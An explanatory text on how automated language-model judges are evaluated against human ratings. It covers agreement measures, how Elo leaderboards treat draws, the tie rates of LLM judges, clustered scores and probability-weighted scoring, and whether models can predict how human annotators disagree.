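A different judge scores best on each measure. The hit rate is the share of a judge's answers that match the most common human rating, which is 2. (In research on confidence intervals, the term means the share of intervals that contain the true value.) The distance is the Wasserstein distance, measured in points on the rating scale. The last column is the average share of people whose range contains the judge's answer.

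The hit rate makes sense if the product needs one label per item and the majority should decide it. The distance is better if the judge has to reproduce disagreement, for example to estimate how many users would object to a reply. The share inside people's ranges is best if the judge has to give one answer that as many people as possible would accept.

That last measure is easy to inflate, because any judge gets a perfect score if careless annotators accept every rating. Developers can guard against this by checking how often one person's rating falls inside the other people's ranges. In the example the average is 47%, so judge B does better than a typical person and judge A does slightly worse.

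Agreement on individual items also differs from agreement on which system is better. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) measures both. It also checks whether a judge favors the same system as people do for pairs of systems where the human preference is statistically significant. Only 23 of the 33 pairs in the study's confirmation data met that condition. For the other ten, the human preference might have been due to chance, so a judge that disagreed with it was not necessarily wrong.

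### What a draw means on a leaderboard

On public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, a user enters a question, sees replies from two anonymous models, and either picks the better one or declares a draw. After each of these battles, the software updates the models' ratings. Under the Elo system, which comes from chess, the expected result for model A is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_B − r_A) / 400))

and its rating changes by K(y − E), where y is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. A model rated 1,200 has an expected result of 0.76 against one rated 1,000. If they draw and K is 32, the stronger model loses 8.3 points and the weaker one gains 8.3. The system therefore treats a draw as evidence that the two models are closer in ability than their ratings suggest.

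Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, using three datasets with about 160,000 battles in total, 30% to 40% of them draws. They took the battles in order and predicted each result, including draws, before updating the ratings. Ignoring draws in the updates improved prediction by a relative 1% to 3%. With an online version of the Bradley-Terry model, for example, accuracy on battles between search-based models rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Leaving out the same number of battles at random made almost no difference, so the gain did not come from using less data.

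The researchers then had GPT-4.1 rate the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 questions from 0 to 5. Draws were 1.37 times as likely for the easiest questions as in other battles, and 1.35 times as likely for the most objective ones. The gap between the two models' ratings had little effect on draws, which were only 4% to 11% less likely even in the 10% of battles with the widest gaps.

This makes sense if a draw is a judgment about two replies rather than two models. If a user asks for the capital of France, a strong model and a weak one will both answer correctly. Their draw reveals little about which would do better on a hard question, yet the Elo system moves their ratings closer together.

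Draws may still contain some information about ability. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* reported more ties between closely matched models on Chatbot Arena, and draws were slightly less common at the widest gaps in Tang and colleagues' data. Some of the improvement from ignoring draws may come from replacing a crude treatment of them. Elo gained 3.0% on average from ignoring them, while TrueSkill, which has its own threshold for draws, gained only 0.5%. Tang and colleagues recommend taking the question into account. One way would be to let the tie threshold in the Rao-Kupper model vary with the question's difficulty, so that a draw on an easy question would hardly affect the ratings.

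### Automated judges and ties

Automated judges can declare far fewer ties than people do. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025) studied 5,103 battles from Search Arena, a leaderboard for models that search the web. In each battle, the models each gave one reply to a single question. Users called 20.5% of the battles ties and said both replies were bad in another 11.4%. GPT-4.1, as the judge, called only 4.25% ties.

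The wording of the prompt may explain part of this gap. It told GPT-4.1 to declare a tie if the replies cited the same sources and contained nearly identical information, and it gave no option to mark both replies as bad. Users could declare a tie for any reason.

The researchers compared GPT-4.1 with a method that counts the relevant facts in each reply and declares a tie when the scores are close. GPT-4.1 picked the opposite winner from the user in 1,102 battles, against 817 for fact counting, mainly because it picked a winner more often. It also picked the same winner as the user in more battles, 2,298 against 1,862. When both the user and the method chose a winner, GPT-4.1 disagreed with the user 32% of the time and fact counting 30%.

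Other judges declare too many ties. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), language models compared search results that differed in relevance and called between 24% and more than 45% of the pairs ties. When they did choose, every model picked the more relevant result more than 85% of the time.

A tie rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how far apart the items are in quality. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) tests judges on pairs for which this difference is known. If two answers have the same content and one only looks better referenced, a tie shows that the judge ignored the difference in appearance, but if one answer is moderately better, a tie means that the judge can no longer tell them apart. An instruction that makes a judge less biased can also make it less discerning, and either effect would raise the overall tie rate.

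Judges disagree more often when they can declare ties. In *MindTailor* (2026), a study of chatbots for emotional support, any two of the three judges gave the same answer in 66% to 76% of comparisons. Leaving out comparisons in which either judge declared a tie raised agreement to between 82% and 91%. Some increase is inevitable, because two possible answers leave less room for disagreement than three, and the comparisons left out are probably the hardest.

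Combining several judges doesn't necessarily help. *LLMAdBench* (2026) gave eight models pairs of chatbot replies containing advertising and asked which reply people would prefer, with ties allowed. The models' majority vote matched the human answer only about 48% to 50% of the time. A single small model trained on human preferences did better, probably because the eight judges made many of the same mistakes.

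Ocampo and colleagues also allowed ties when they had 12 open models compare the quality of arguments. The best, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, gave the same answer as the crowd worker in 53% of comparisons. Always giving the most common human answer would have matched in 47%. Scores calculated from the model's comparisons correlated with scores based on people's comparisons at 0.33 to 0.48, depending on the type of correlation.

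The researchers call the model's agreement moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.493. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, so random answers should score about 0, but the paper reports 0.286 for them. A rough calculation from the percentages gives the best model a kappa of about 0.25. The highest score any judge could reach is unknown, because only one person judged each pair.

### Scores that bunch together

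Developers can also ask a judge to score one reply at a time, but two replies tie whenever they get the same score. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, had 12 models score pairs of replies to 5,000 prompts, ten times each. Even the most consistent judges gave their most common score only 70% to 80% of the time. Most scores were near the top of the scale, even for the worse reply in a pair.

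The researchers compared these scores with GPT-4's preferences. Their figures imply the following results for two of the judges:

| Judge and scale | Better reply scored higher | Same score | Worse reply scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, 1 to 5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B, 1 to 10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| InternLM 20B, 1 to 5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM 20B, 1 to 10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

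A longer scale reduced the number of ties for both judges. Most of Llama's former ties became correct answers, but InternLM's split about evenly between correct and incorrect answers, so the finer scale added only noise to its judgments. A low tie rate therefore does not prove that a judge can tell replies apart.

Even 20 possible scores may not be enough to distinguish between replies. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge scored four candidate replies to each prompt so that the developer could keep the best. It gave the same score to 67% of pairs, and in 99% of cases at least two replies tied for the top score. Asking the judge to compare two replies directly recovered some of the differences lost in the scores.

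Girrbach and colleagues instead used the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible score before it answers. If a judge gives 8 a probability of 60% and 9 a probability of 40%, the weighted score is 8.4. If the remaining 40% is on 7, the weighted score is 7.6. The judge would most likely write "8" in both cases. Weighted scores and a related method raised average accuracy by up to five percentage points compared with ordinary scores from 1 to 10. The tests left out pairs that people had called ties, so they could not show whether the method also gives different scores to replies that deserve the same one.

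Averaging the probabilities also discards information about the judge's uncertainty. A judge that puts all its probability on 4 and one that splits it evenly between 2 and 6 both produce a weighted score of 4, just as Ruth and Omar gave the same point rating. Storing the probabilities would preserve the difference.

### Asking a language model for a range

A judge can also give a range directly. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, GPT-5.1 set the acceptable ranges for 8,376 test questions on the scale from −3 to +3. The researchers compared these ranges with those GPT-4o had recorded when it wrote the questions.

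Both bounds matched exactly for 30.5% of the questions, and both were within one level for 83.2%. On average, the two ranges shared 80% of the levels that either of them covered. High overlap was easy to get because the stored ranges were long, covering four to six of the seven levels. A rater that always answered −3 to +3 would have averaged 71% overlap, but it would have been within one level at both ends for only a third of the questions. The 83.2% is therefore better evidence than the overlap that GPT-5.1 responded to the content.

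GPT-5.1 tended to lengthen the shortest ranges and shorten the longest ones. It matched about 8% of the four-level ranges exactly, compared with 56% of the six-level ones. If a judge did the same with toxicity ratings, it would understate the difference between clear comments and ambiguous ones. But the study compared one model's ranges with another's, so it doesn't show whether either would match the ranges people give.

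### Predicting how people will split

An automated judge can be useful for disputed items if it can predict that people will disagree, even when its own ratings show no uncertainty. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can predict such disagreement in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, using questions about hate speech, emotions in online posts, and which of two chatbot replies is more helpful. They compared reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 series, trained on problems with checkable answers, with ordinary chat models of similar size. The ordinary models either answered directly or first reasoned step by step.

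One test used only items on which at least a third of annotators disagreed with the majority. The models had to predict the share of people who would choose a given label. These are the average errors across five model sizes, without examples in the prompt:

| Question | Ordinary model, direct answer | Ordinary model, step by step | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| More helpful reply | 0.272 | 0.202 | 0.240 |
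| Hate speech | 0.233 | 0.207 | 0.222 |
| Positive emotion | 0.294 | 0.237 | 0.260 |
| Negative emotion | 0.279 | 0.217 | 0.261 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.223 | 0.193 | 0.246 |

The reasoning models did worse on all five questions than ordinary models that reasoned step by step, although they usually did better than ordinary models that answered directly. Making them reason for longer rarely helped. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which the two types of model gave different predictions. They found that the reasoning model usually reasoned as if everyone would apply the guidelines the same way, while the ordinary model took more account of differences between people.

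None of these averages is good. The true share was always between one-third and two-thirds, so predicting 50% every time would have given an error of at most 0.167. The models were not told that all the items were divided, but the comparison shows how strongly their predictions leaned toward agreement. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

On a random sample of items, the difference between reasoning and ordinary models was less clear. Ni and colleagues used two measures there because predictions can be close to the true shares and still get the more disputed item wrong. Suppose 33% of people call one comment hateful and 40% call another hateful, so the second is more disputed. Predictions of 40% and 33% are off by an average of 7 points but reverse the order. Predictions of 15% and 40% are off by an average of 9 points but get the order right. The second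 pair is more useful for a project that sends disputed comments to more annotators.

Asking a model what share of annotators would say "yes" predicted disagreement better than asking it ten times for the most likely answer and counting the results, with a smaller error in more than 90% of 120 comparisons. Repeated answers were better only for predicting the majority's choice, so the variation in a model's repeated answers is a poor measure of how much people disagree.

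Changing the wording of the question may reveal more about which items people disagree on. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that most of the models it tested gave answers that varied more between prompts on texts that human coders disagreed about. The main exception was Mistral's model, whose answers varied less on those texts, so a project would need some human answers to check a model before using it to find disputed items.
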